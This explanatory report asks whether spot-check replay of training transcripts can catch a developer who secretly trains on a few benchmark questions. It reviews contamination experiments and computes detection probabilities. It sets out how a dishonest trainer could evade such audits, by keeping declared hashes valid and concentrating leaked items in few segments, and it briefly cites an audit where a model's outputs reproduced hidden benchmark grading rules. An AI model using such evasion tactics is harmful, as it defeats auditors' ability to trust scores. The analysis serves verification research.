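# Whether spot-check verification of training can detect a few inserted benchmark items

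## Training transcripts, spot checks and undeclared test items

Spot-check verification of training is a proposed way for an outside party to check which data went into an AI model without repeating all of its training. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and the outside party reruns a few randomly chosen parts and compares the results with the record. Its proponents intend it for regulators and for countries that make agreements about AI without trusting each other. A more demanding use would be to catch a developer who trained on a few questions from a public test and left them out of the record.

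A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) calls it a standardized test for AI, and credits one benchmark, the image-classification contest ImageNet, with setting off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Developers still use benchmark scores to decide which model is stronger and which training method to adopt.

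A benchmark score measures ability only if the test questions were not in the model's training data. Their presence there is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorize every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI used one of its models to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. This could have happened without cheating, because the tasks come from public code repositories that many developers use to train models.

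*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a more blatant case. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out other problems from the same test set with their reference solutions, none of which were in its input. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowers the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first to last of the four models compared. The model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided, so the reproduced items contributed at most 16.6 points.

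This kind of evidence requires a model that has memorized a test well enough to recite it. A list of the training data would be more direct evidence, but the developer supplies the list and can falsify it if they have something to hide. This is why there is interest in ways to prove that the list is accurate.

### The Proof-of-Training-Data problem

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the problem Proof-of-Training-Data and defined it formally. A trainer (they write "Prover") wants to convince a verifier that a model's final weights came from training on a particular dataset. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

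The trainer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the training code and settings, the random seeds (numbers that make the computer's random choices repeatable), and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. The declared sequence is the transcript's ordered list of data, which may not be accurate.

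The definition requires an honest transcript to pass the verifier's tests with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and a transcript that declares any dataset other than the true one to fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever computationally feasible method the trainer used to forge it. Both δ₁ and δ₂ are far below one half. The definition allows an honest transcript some chance of failing partly because hardware noise keeps two runs of the same training from ending in exactly the same weights. Read literally, the definition covers the omission of a single test question, since that makes the declared dataset differ from the true one. Choi and colleagues offer a set of heuristic tests, which they call an opening proposal, and do not say that the tests meet this standard.

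They assume that the verifier sees everything in the transcript, including trade secrets, and keeps it confidential. They also assume that the trainer is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will lie only if it expects to go undetected. Fallible checks can deter such a trainer if it considers the detection probability, the chance that at least one check exposes the undeclared data, too high to risk.

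To meet the definition, Choi and colleagues argue, a protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

- Uniqueness: the trainer must not be able to find a second dataset, different from the true one, that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints, even with a large amount of time to look for it.
- Faithfulness: if the trainer supplies checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced, the verifier should be able to tell.

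Uniqueness matters because a trainer could forge a transcript by declaring that the model's starting weights were identical to its final weights and that training took no steps. This transcript would be internally consistent but would contain no information about the training data, so a protocol has to restrict which training runs are acceptable. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Choi and colleagues replaced the two named conditions with a list of attacks. In one of these, "data addition", the trainer trains on all the declared data plus some undeclared data.

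### Origin in Proof-of-Learning

The practice of logging checkpoints and rerunning some of them comes from the older problem of how a party can show that it did the computation behind a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) considers two situations where this matters. Several parties may claim the same model, which one of them may have stolen, or an owner may outsource training to machines it does not control and want to know that the results are genuine.

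Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) describe a spot-check method in the blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*. The verifier picks a checkpoint from the log, recomputes the next stretch of training from the logged data and settings, and accepts the stretch if the result is close enough to the next logged checkpoint. Rerunning a segment or a single update and comparing the result with the log is called a replay. Replaying everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier replays only a part. They found that checking the one or two largest weight updates in each pass through the data was enough to catch the forgeries they had considered, because genuine updates tend to be small.

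The adversary in Proof-of-Learning wants credit for a training run without doing the computation it requires. A trainer who secretly adds test questions, by contrast, has done all of the declared work and slightly more. Proof-of-Training-Data has to establish exactly which data the trainer used, and it has to hold against any trainer with feasible resources, including one who uses more computation than the honest run would take. Choi and colleagues therefore describe it as strictly harder than Proof-of-Learning. Any solution to it also solves Proof-of-Learning, because the size of the dataset gives the amount of computation.

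### Hashes and the order of the data

Choi and colleagues use a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool, for uniqueness. It converts a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A person can therefore commit to a document without showing it. For example, someone can publish the hash of a prediction today and release the text next year, and any reader can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the original.

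The scheme uses hashes to take two choices out of the trainer's hands: the random weights at which training starts, and the order in which the data come. The trainer hashes each item of the dataset, d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes end to end, appends a 32-bit number, and hashes the whole string again:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

H is the hash function and ∘ stands for joining. The trainer may choose any value for the appended number, s_rand, which makes it possible to run several experiments on the same data. The result, s, seeds two publicly known generators. One produces the starting weights, and the other produces a shuffled order for the dataset. The trainer can also hold out the last items in the shuffled order from training and use them for later tests. A verifier with the dataset, or just the hashes of its items, can recompute s and check whether the transcript's starting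 weights and data order match it.

Changing one bit of one item changes that item's hash, which changes the seed and therefore the starting weights and the entire data order. Suppose a trainer completes a run on a dataset that includes some benchmark questions, then deletes the questions before handing over the transcript. The shortened dataset gives a new seed, so the first checkpoint no longer matches the starting weights derived from the seed, and the later checkpoints don't match the derived data order. Choi and colleagues test the order statistically. Their test relies on the tendency of a checkpoint to memorize the data just before it more strongly than other data. It can show whether an item belongs to a given segment but not where in the segment it falls, so the trainer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

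The same rule makes it harder for a trainer to forge a transcript by picking "random" starting weights that are already close to the desired end point, or by arranging the data so that each update pushes the weights in a convenient direction. Part of the security argument is informal, in particular the claim that nobody could search through seeds until one produced a chosen final model.

The rule also requires the dataset to exist before training begins, or at least to arrive in large batches. Choi and colleagues say it does not apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the training material is generated as the model acts and receives rewards. This is a large gap for contamination in particular. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of those stages. In that audit, 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts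 included grading rules that exist only in a benchmark's hidden tests, while none of its predecessor's attempts did.

### Declared and undeclared items

A test question inside the declared sequence can be found by searching the text. Soofi S is an open German and English language model whose developers published its training dataset. Shortly after the release, outsiders searched the dataset and found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, both in English and in machine translation into German. The revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), confirms the contamination and recomputes the averages without GPQA. It also reports that the contamination was not visible in the training signals the developers observed. A search for exact wording will miss paraphrased and translated questions, so finding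 even declared items takes some effort.

An undeclared item is a test question that was used in training but is missing from the declared sequence, so no search of the declared data can find it. The hash rule does not help either if the trainer plans ahead. The trainer can compute the seed from the clean dataset, start from the prescribed weights, follow the prescribed order, and add the test questions to existing batches or put them in extra batches in between. Every hash still matches, because the hashes cover only what the trainer declared. Choi and colleagues note in passing that interleaving a second dataset does not violate uniqueness, and they treat it as data addition.

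If all the inserted questions go into a single segment, the insertion violates faithfulness only there. The checkpoint at the end of that segment differs from the one the declared data would have produced, but every later segment starts from the altered checkpoint and replays correctly. The false part of the transcript can therefore be very short, however long the effect on the model lasts.

A verifier can also run low-compute tests of memorization, but, as Choi and colleagues observe, it cannot test a model's memory of data without knowing what the data are. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use test-set contamination as their example of undeclared data use, and add that the expected pattern of memorization on the declared data does not rule out additions. Benchmark questions are something of an exception, because the verifier can usually get the benchmark and so knows which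 items to test for. Showing that a particular item was absent from training is still an unsolved problem in general, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as a topic for future research.

### What an efficient verifier gives up

Replaying the entire training run would in principle expose an undeclared item, within the limits set by hardware noise. Choi and colleagues reject this as too expensive, because a government that did it routinely would need to spend as much on audit computing as all AI developers together spend on training.

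The protocol begins with the checks that need little compute. The verifier confirms that the transcript ends in the model under examination and that the starting weights and data order follow from the hash. For every segment, the verifier samples about 1% of the data and looks for anything odd, such as a checkpoint that shows no particular memorization of the data just before it, a sudden change in the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts text), or weights that moved much further than in neighbouring segments. The new tests among these use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier lists suspicious segments for replay and adds some others at random. Those random replays are the spot check, and only they do not depend on the trainer having left a visible sign.

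Choi and colleagues write that any verifier who does far less work than the trainer is "near certain" to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few points. They chose to focus on deceptions that involve a substantial fraction of the data. They list small-scale additions among the method's limitations and conclude that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden triggers for forbidden behaviour). In an appendix, they include finding out whether a model trained on one particular item among a verifier's possible aims, but they have no test that does this for an item the trainer did not declare.

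Choi and colleagues base the concession on the resources that checking requires. They did not test it by inserting a handful of questions, and the additions they tried were thousands of times larger. The concession also applies to only one design, with long segments and few replays, so a scheme that kept a finer record might do better.

### A running example

In the same paper's main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on web text. Each update of the weights used one batch of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000, which divided the training into 18 segments.

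Suppose the trainer also used twenty undeclared test questions of 100 tokens each. Nobody has run this version of the experiment, so the figures below are calculated.

| Quantity | Tokens | The 2,000 undeclared tokens in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One batch | 491,520 | 0.4% |
| One segment | 491.5 million | about 1 in 246,000 |
| Whole run | 8.85 billion | about 1 in 4.4 million |

A hundred tokens is enough for a short multiple-choice question and its answer. GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions, so twenty are about a tenth of it, and recalling all twenty perfectly could raise a model's score by at most about ten percentage points. It would take an experiment to find out whether a model gains anything like that from seeing each question once among billions of other tokens.

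In the simplest case, the trainer puts all twenty questions into one batch, once, and runs the other 17,999 updates exactly as declared. Seventeen of the 18 segments would then pass any replay, and each replay would take the verifier about 5.6% of the original training compute. The trainer could also repeat the questions, or save them for the last segment so that the model has less time to forget them. Either choice might raise the benchmark score further, but might also leave more for a verifier to find.

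## Controlled experiments on how much exposure raises a benchmark score

How much a verifier should worry about a few undeclared questions depends partly on how much they raise the model's benchmark score. Researchers measure this by deliberately training a model on some test questions and comparing its scores on those with its scores on questions it did not see. The dose of a test item is how many times the model saw it and how late in training. Some experiments add the items during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Others add them during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage that uses a small, selected dataset. The same number of exposures can have very different effects in the two stages.

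### Copies of a whole test set in pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small language models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The models had 34, 62, 93, 153 or 344 million weights. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight regardless of the number of copies, so each added copy replaced some web text. For the main comparison, the model wrote out its solution, always choosing the most likely next token, and a program checked the final answer.

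With 10 or fewer copies of the test set in the training text, accuracy stayed near that of the uncontaminated models, which is close to zero at this size. At around 100 copies, it rose sharply to the maximum. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies is a very large dose, making up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's.

The loss on the test solutions moved much sooner. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the different model sizes:

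L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the compute spent on pretraining. The second term shrinks as compute grows, so the loss approaches a floor, E(R), but never reaches it. The fitted floor for clean data was 3.594, and almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test set had a lower loss. Taken at face value, this means that one copy of the test set lowers the loss more than infinite compute on clean data would. With 316 copies, the floor was 0.0347.

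This is the best evidence that a very small exposure inflates results, but it has limits. The floor is extrapolated from five small models, each trained once. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for the correct token, which is poor for mathematical text, and a much larger model trained on clean data would probably do better. The comparison with infinite compute would then fail, although the drop in loss after one copy would still be real. Part of that drop may also come from the model learning the general notation and phrasing of MATH from 5,000 worked solutions, rather than from learning individual problems.

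### Why loss falls before accuracy rises

Researchers measure loss by having the model predict each token from the correct text before it. On the test, the model has to continue from its own output, so one wrong token can lead it away from the memorized solution. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, far below the clean floor. But if it samples each token from its probabilities, its chance of reproducing a 200-token solution is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The chance is much higher if the model always chooses the most likely token, because the correct token then only has to rank first, but it still has to do so at nearly every step.

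Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a second fitted formula. In most of their models, the loss at the t-th token of a solution is roughly E + A·t^(−α), where the three constants depend on the model and the number of copies. Adding up the losses gives the approximate chance of getting through a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp( −E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) · (T^(1−α) − 1) )

If E is clearly above zero, the model's chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with the solution's length. With more copies, E is close to zero and the chance depends on α. If α is 1 or less, the model can recite fairly long solutions, but its chance still falls towards zero as they get longer. If α is above 1, the model's certainty grows faster than its errors accumulate, so the chance levels off above zero as solutions get longer.

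In these tests, accuracy fell as solutions got longer. It also fell when the model chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. For models that had seen 1,000 copies, this change cut accuracy by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models.

The high scores depended on the exact text. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models one version of the test that kept the numbers but reworded the text, and another that changed only the numbers. Accuracy was at most 0.04% on both, even for models trained on 316 copies.

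Reproducing a written solution is a demanding test of memory. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and evaluators often score them by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. A slight rise in the probability of the correct option can then be enough to change the model's answer, so less exposure might be needed to raise the score.

### Repetition

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested how much exposure raises accuracy on a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, and MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. They removed near-duplicate questions and divided the rest into groups. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of training and added each of the others to the pretraining text 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, with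 the questions at random positions and in exactly the form that the evaluation uses. Since every group had the same mix of benchmarks, the difference between a group's accuracy and that of the unseen group measures the effect of exposure, excluding anything the model learned about the general style of the questions.

The accuracies below, in percent, are for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed compute budget.

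| Weights | Never seen | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four exposures already raise accuracy by 6 to 16 points, although the MATH models showed no gain from the same number. In preliminary runs, Bordt and colleagues found that a single exposure often changed accuracy by one or two points, within their margin of error, so they left it out of the main experiments. From the result for four exposures, they estimate that one could add as much as three points.

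Larger models gain more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four exposures raised the score of the model with 124 million weights by 5 points and the score of the one with 1.6 billion by 20 points.

### Forgetting and timing

Training on more clean data reduces the gain from exposure. For the smallest model, 12 exposures raised the score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. The running example's model trains on about 3.6 times the Chinchilla amount, so even if one exposure raised accuracy on a question by three points, seeing twenty questions once would add less than one correct answer on average.

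Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions early in training, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts, and then continued on clean text to find out whether the model had forgotten the questions or never learned them. The contaminated questions had a clear advantage at first, and every group still had some after one more Chinchilla amount. After five, the advantage in accuracy was gone, even for questions inserted 144 times. Complete forgetting required new text. When they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, the forgetting stopped partway.

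Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar dilution on MATH. Training on up to 16 times as much fresh text lowered test loss for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones.

Late exposure should therefore raise scores more than early exposure, and Bordt and colleagues found this when they compared questions by where their random positions happened to fall. Questions that appeared mostly early in training gained the least, those that appeared mostly near the end gained more, and those spread evenly over the run gained the most. Bordt and colleagues suggest that spacing helps the model remember. They compared average positions, with several exposures per question, so the result does not show what happens if a trainer saves one batch of questions for the end of training.

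Bordt and colleagues came closer to that case with a larger model, the open model OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They took a checkpoint from the middle of its training and trained it on four benchmarks, showing it each question four times. Average accuracy rose by 17 points, and a trainer who stopped there would have kept the whole gain. When the team resumed ordinary pretraining for 13% of the remaining steps, 87% of the gain disappeared. Two of the benchmarks had no significant advantage left, and the other two kept about 2 points.

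Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every update. If γᵢ is the learning rate (the size of the step) at update i and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of update t₁ has shrunk by update t₂ to a fraction

w = (1 − γ₍t₁+1₎λ) · (1 − γ₍t₁+2₎λ) · … · (1 − γ₍t₂₎λ)

In tests, the smallest model forgot faster than this fraction predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use the fraction as a rough lower limit on forgetting in runs too expensive to repeat. By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. Bordt and colleagues calculated these figures from the training settings, but had to assume the strength of the decay for Llama 3. An early update can also have lasting indirect effects, because it changes the starting point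 for all later updates.

The same algebra suggests that the last batch of pretraining is not the best place to insert a test question, though none of these experiments tested this directly. An update enters the final weights multiplied by its learning rate and by the decay that follows. The last updates have no time to decay, but they are very small because trainers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run. A trainer can avoid this problem by adding a fine-tuning stage with its own learning rate schedule.

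### Leaks in fine-tuning

A fine-tuning dataset may have only thousands of examples, so a few hundred test questions can be a large share of it. The model usually trains on the dataset several times, with little or no pretraining afterward during which it could forget the questions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, to reason step by step before answering. One version trained on 10,000 clean examples. The other also trained on 622 questions, half of those in six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. The dataset had three copies of each question and training went through it five times, so this version trained on each question 15 times. It scored 47.2% on average, against 38.4% for the clean version.

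The gain survived further training better than the gains from pretraining did. After a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and the clean one 40.5%, so about five of the nine points remained. In a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about six points remained. Bordt and colleagues saw complete forgetting, but in far longer pretraining runs, so the results are compatible. Reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, without the leak in fine-tuning, did not raise the Qwen model's score. In that experiment, the model was rewarded for its own attempts and never saw a solution.

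Smaller leaks can also raise a score. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on three passes through 1,000 examples, 100 of which were questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. They compared the change in accuracy on these leaked questions with the change on 100 other questions kept out of training. Averaged over four training runs per model, the leaked questions gained 25 points relative to the others, and the gain ranged from 12.5 to 46 points across models.

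Scores also rose 19 points on unseen paraphrases of the leaked questions, whereas in the MATH experiment, rewording the questions removed the whole effect. A plausible reason is that the models in this experiment had already learned to solve some such problems before the leak and could connect a reworded problem with the one they had seen, while the models trained from scratch on MATH could only recite memorized answers.

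A model can improve on leaked questions relative to untouched ones while its overall benchmark score falls. OLMo-2-1B, the model with the 46-point relative gain, lost 34 points on the untouched questions in one run because the fine-tuning damaged its arithmetic in general. Its accuracy on the leaked questions can then have risen by only about 12 points, and its score over all 200 questions would have fallen by about 11. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 9 points on the untouched questions and rose about 15 on the leaked ones, so the overall score rose about 3.

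The form of the leaked text matters as much as the number of exposures. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, into StableLM-2-1.6B. In their first attempt, each example listed the options and ended with the letter of the correct one. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on the others rose by 4. The scoring program compared the probabilities of the options' texts without showing the model any letters, and the training had taught the model to favour whichever option came first in the list. In the second attempt, each example gave the question followed by the text of the correct answer. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose from 46% to 100%, a gain of 49 points relative to the untouched questions. Three reruns gave gains of 46 to 50 points, and the same fine-tuning without any leak produced a difference of about one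 point.

Opoku and Banahene had committed in advance to stop after the first ARC attempt, but they disclose that they broke this rule because their formatting of the leak had caused the failure. The failure is still informative, because a trainer who knows how an evaluator will score a test can format the questions to match, and one who guesses wrong may lose points. The pretraining experiments used the evaluation's own format, so they are close to the best case for a trainer.

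There is less evidence on a single pass in fine-tuning. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed published answers from Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark test sets. They measured how much fine-tuning widened the gap between each model's scores on the original questions and on paraphrases. The gap grew by 6.2 points on average after one pass, and by 18.7 after the dataset's standard leak, which used more passes. It did not grow in models trained only on the benchmark's official training questions. Leaked questions also raise scores on paraphrases, as the GSM8K experiment found, so the full effect was probably larger than these figures.

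### The most that a few items can add

These experiments leaked hundreds or thousands of questions. With only a handful, there is a simple limit on the benefit. If a trainer leaks k questions from a benchmark of N, only those k improve, and the model would have answered a fraction a of them correctly anyway, then

gain ≤ (k / N) · (1 − a)

The trainer can choose questions that the model gets wrong, so a = 0 and the limit is k/N. The table gives this limit for five leaked questions on three benchmarks. AIME is an annual American mathematics exam with 30 questions. The other columns replace perfect recall with average gains from the experiments above: three points per question for one exposure in pretraining, 25 for the GSM8K leak and 49 for the successful ARC leak. These averages are only a rough guide to gains on other benchmarks.

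| Benchmark | Limit | One exposure in pretraining | GSM8K leak | ARC leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, 30 questions | 16.7 points | 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 198 questions | 2.5 points | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| MATH, 5,000 questions | 0.1 points | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Benchmark size makes more difference than any other factor in the table. Five questions could move a model from average to impressive on AIME, but they cannot produce a noticeable gain on MATH. Even all 30 AIME questions would be a tiny addition to a training dataset.

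Questions that were not leaked can improve too. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene leaked 60 of 120 arithmetic questions into a model with 360 million weights. Its advantage on original wording over paraphrases rose by 2 points compared with a model trained on other arithmetic problems, but the rise was no larger for the leaked questions than for the rest. They suggest that the model had learned the style of the whole set. A gain of 2 points across a large benchmark would far exceed the limit in the table. However, this gain came from leaking half the set, and five questions would presumably teach the model much less about its style. Fine-tuning can also damage the model, which lowers its score and can cancel the gain entirely.

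### When the gain changes a ranking

Developers and customers mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, so a gain matters most if it changes how the models rank. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their answers to the original questions of four benchmarks, and again by their answers to paraphrases. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. They attribute this to any contamination being similar across the models, so that it raises all the scores together.

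Paraphrases are a weak control here because a leak that raises scores on both the original and the paraphrased questions distorts both rankings equally. Xiao and Cheng also compared the original ranking with one based on newly generated questions, which avoids most of this problem, and the correlation was still 0.972.

We can infer little about a single trainer who cheats on purpose from a stable ranking of public models. When Xiao and Cheng placed the deliberately contaminated models in the GSM8K ranking, the one with the standard leak fell 10 places once they scored it on paraphrases. One with a higher learning rate fell 17, and one trained on the test set for a single pass fell 4. In a simulation where half the models had an unfair advantage, the advantage had to reach about 16 points before the ranking as a whole changed much. A much smaller advantage can swap two neighbouring models.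 If they are one point apart, five well-chosen questions could be enough on AIME or GPQA-Diamond, but not on MATH.

Very small exposure therefore inflates scores only under certain conditions. A few questions that a model sees once, early in a long pretraining run, will probably add nothing measurable to its score, even if they briefly lower its loss. To benefit, a dishonest trainer would need to repeat the questions throughout pretraining or train on them for a few passes in a late fine-tuning stage, in either case using the evaluator's format and a short benchmark. The thresholds for the largest current models are uncertain because the pretraining experiments stop at 1.6 billion weights for models trained from scratch and 7 billion for continued training. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which would lower the threshold, but they also train on much more text afterwards, which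 would raise it.

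## Calculations of how many segments must be replayed

The way a dishonest trainer uses undeclared test questions affects both the gain in score and the chance that a verifier finds them. Repeating the questions throughout pretraining makes many segments of the transcript false, while using them only in one short stretch may make just one segment false. A spot check can expose the questions only if the verifier replays a segment that contains some of them. The detection probabilities below come from simple counting and assume that replaying a false segment always reveals that it is false. If replays sometimes miss this, the true probabilities are lower.

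### The chance of drawing a bad segment

Suppose a transcript has m segments, the trainer used undeclared items in b of them (the bad segments), and the verifier replays q segments chosen at random. There are C(m, q) equally likely ways to choose q segments out of m, and C(m − b, q) of these include no bad segment. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − C(m − b, q) / C(m, q)

Cancelling common factors turns the fraction into a product of b terms:

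(m − q)/m · (m − q − 1)/(m − 1) · … · (m − q − b + 1)/(m − b + 1)

The first term is the chance that the verifier leaves out one particular bad segment. The second is the chance of leaving out another as well, and so on. If f = q/m is the fraction of segments that the verifier checks, the first term equals 1 − f and the later ones are slightly smaller, so

P ≥ 1 − (1 − f)^b

The two sides are almost equal when b is small compared with the number of segments. With one bad segment, the product has a single term and P is exactly f, so a verifier who replays a tenth of the run has a one-in-ten chance of finding the questions.

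Setting the right-hand side to 95% and solving for f gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/b). The figures in the table and later figures without a named author are original calculations.

| Bad segments | Fraction to check for 50% detection | Fraction to check for 95% detection | Detection probability when checking 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 78% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 45% | 5% |
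| 10 | 7% | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 6% | 39% |
| 299 | 0.2% | 1% | 95% |

The formula is a standard one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply it to a different problem, which is to check that someone has honestly quantized a model (stored its weights with less precision, so that it runs on smaller computers). Their verifier recomputes a random sample of small blocks of weights. They also prove two bounds, which in the notation above are

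1 − e^(−qb/m) ≤ P ≤ qb/m

The verifier's sample contains qb/m bad segments on average. If this average is far below one, the detection probability is close to qb/m, and if it is three, the detection probability is at least 95%. Liu and Tsai give the example of a model with 7 billion weights in about 27 million blocks, 100 of which someone has altered. The verifier must recompute at least 260,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of detecting the change, and 810,000 are enough.

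They conclude that spot-checking is "weakest where detection matters most" and recommend recomputing everything whenever possible. This is reasonable for quantization, which takes little compute, but the purpose of spot-checking training is to avoid recomputing all of it.

In the GPT-2 example, there are 18 segments. If the trainer has put all twenty questions in one of them, 17 replays find it with a probability of 94.4%, so the verifier has to replay all 18 to reach 95%. If the trainer has divided the questions between two segments, the verifier misses both with probability

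(18 − q)(17 − q) / (18 · 17)

If two of 18 segments are bad, the chance that randomly chosen replays miss both is 6.5% for 13 replays and 3.9% for 14, so a verifier who wants at least a 95% chance of detection needs 14. Five bad segments require 8 replays and ten require 4. If every segment is bad, one replay is enough.

A trainer trying to avoid detection will want to put the benchmark questions in as few segments as possible, but may have to give up some of the gain in score. In the pretraining experiments of Bordt and colleagues, scores rose most when the exposures were spread evenly over the run. Suppose a trainer wants the model to see each question 12 times and spreads the repetitions over 12 of the 18 segments. Three replays then have a 97.5% chance of finding at least one of those segments. If all the repetitions are in one segment, the chance falls to 16.7%. The experiments do not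 show how much of the gain would remain in that case.

### Replay cost and finer checkpoints

Choi and colleagues estimate that training takes s·n compute, where s is the compute for the gradient of one data point and n is the number of data points. Replaying q of m equal segments takes s·n·q/m, which is a fraction f = q/m of the training compute. If one segment is bad, the probability of detecting it is also f, so a verifier who uses 1% of the training compute on random replays has a 1% chance of success. This quantifies their remark that an efficient verifier is almost certain to miss a change to a few data points.

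Saving checkpoints more often does not help if there is only one bad update. With 18,000 segments of one update each, replaying one segment takes a thousandth of the compute it would with 18 segments, but the segment is also a thousand times less likely to include the bad update. For a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier still has to replay 95% of the run.

More frequent checkpoints do help when many bad updates are close together. Suppose the trainer adds questions to 299 consecutive updates, all within one of the 18 long segments. With 18 segments, only one is bad, so the verifier has to replay the whole run for 95% detection. With a checkpoint after every update, 299 segments are bad, and replaying 1% of the updates is enough. A 2026 prototype samples updates at this rate, and it reaches 95% detection only if at least 299 updates are bad. More checkpoints also need more storage. At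 four bytes per weight, a checkpoint of this GPT-2 model takes about 0.5 gigabytes, so 18 of them take about 9 gigabytes and 18,000 take about 9 terabytes. Replay also requires storing the optimizer's internal values, which adds to these totals.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask the trainer to rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, then repeat this on the shorter pieces until one is short enough to replay. Each replay then takes less compute, but the chance of catching a bad piece does not improve for a given amount of replay. If the verifier chooses one of 18 segments at random and then one of ten pieces within it, it replays 1/180 of the run and has a 1 in 180 chance of hitting a single bad piece.

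### A parallel in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a similar sampling problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, partly by measuring a random sample of the items that a plant operator has declared. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain how the agency sets the size of the sample. Its performance measure is the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. The agency uses an approximation to the exact formula. The usual approximation in this field is

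n = N · (1 − β^(1/d))

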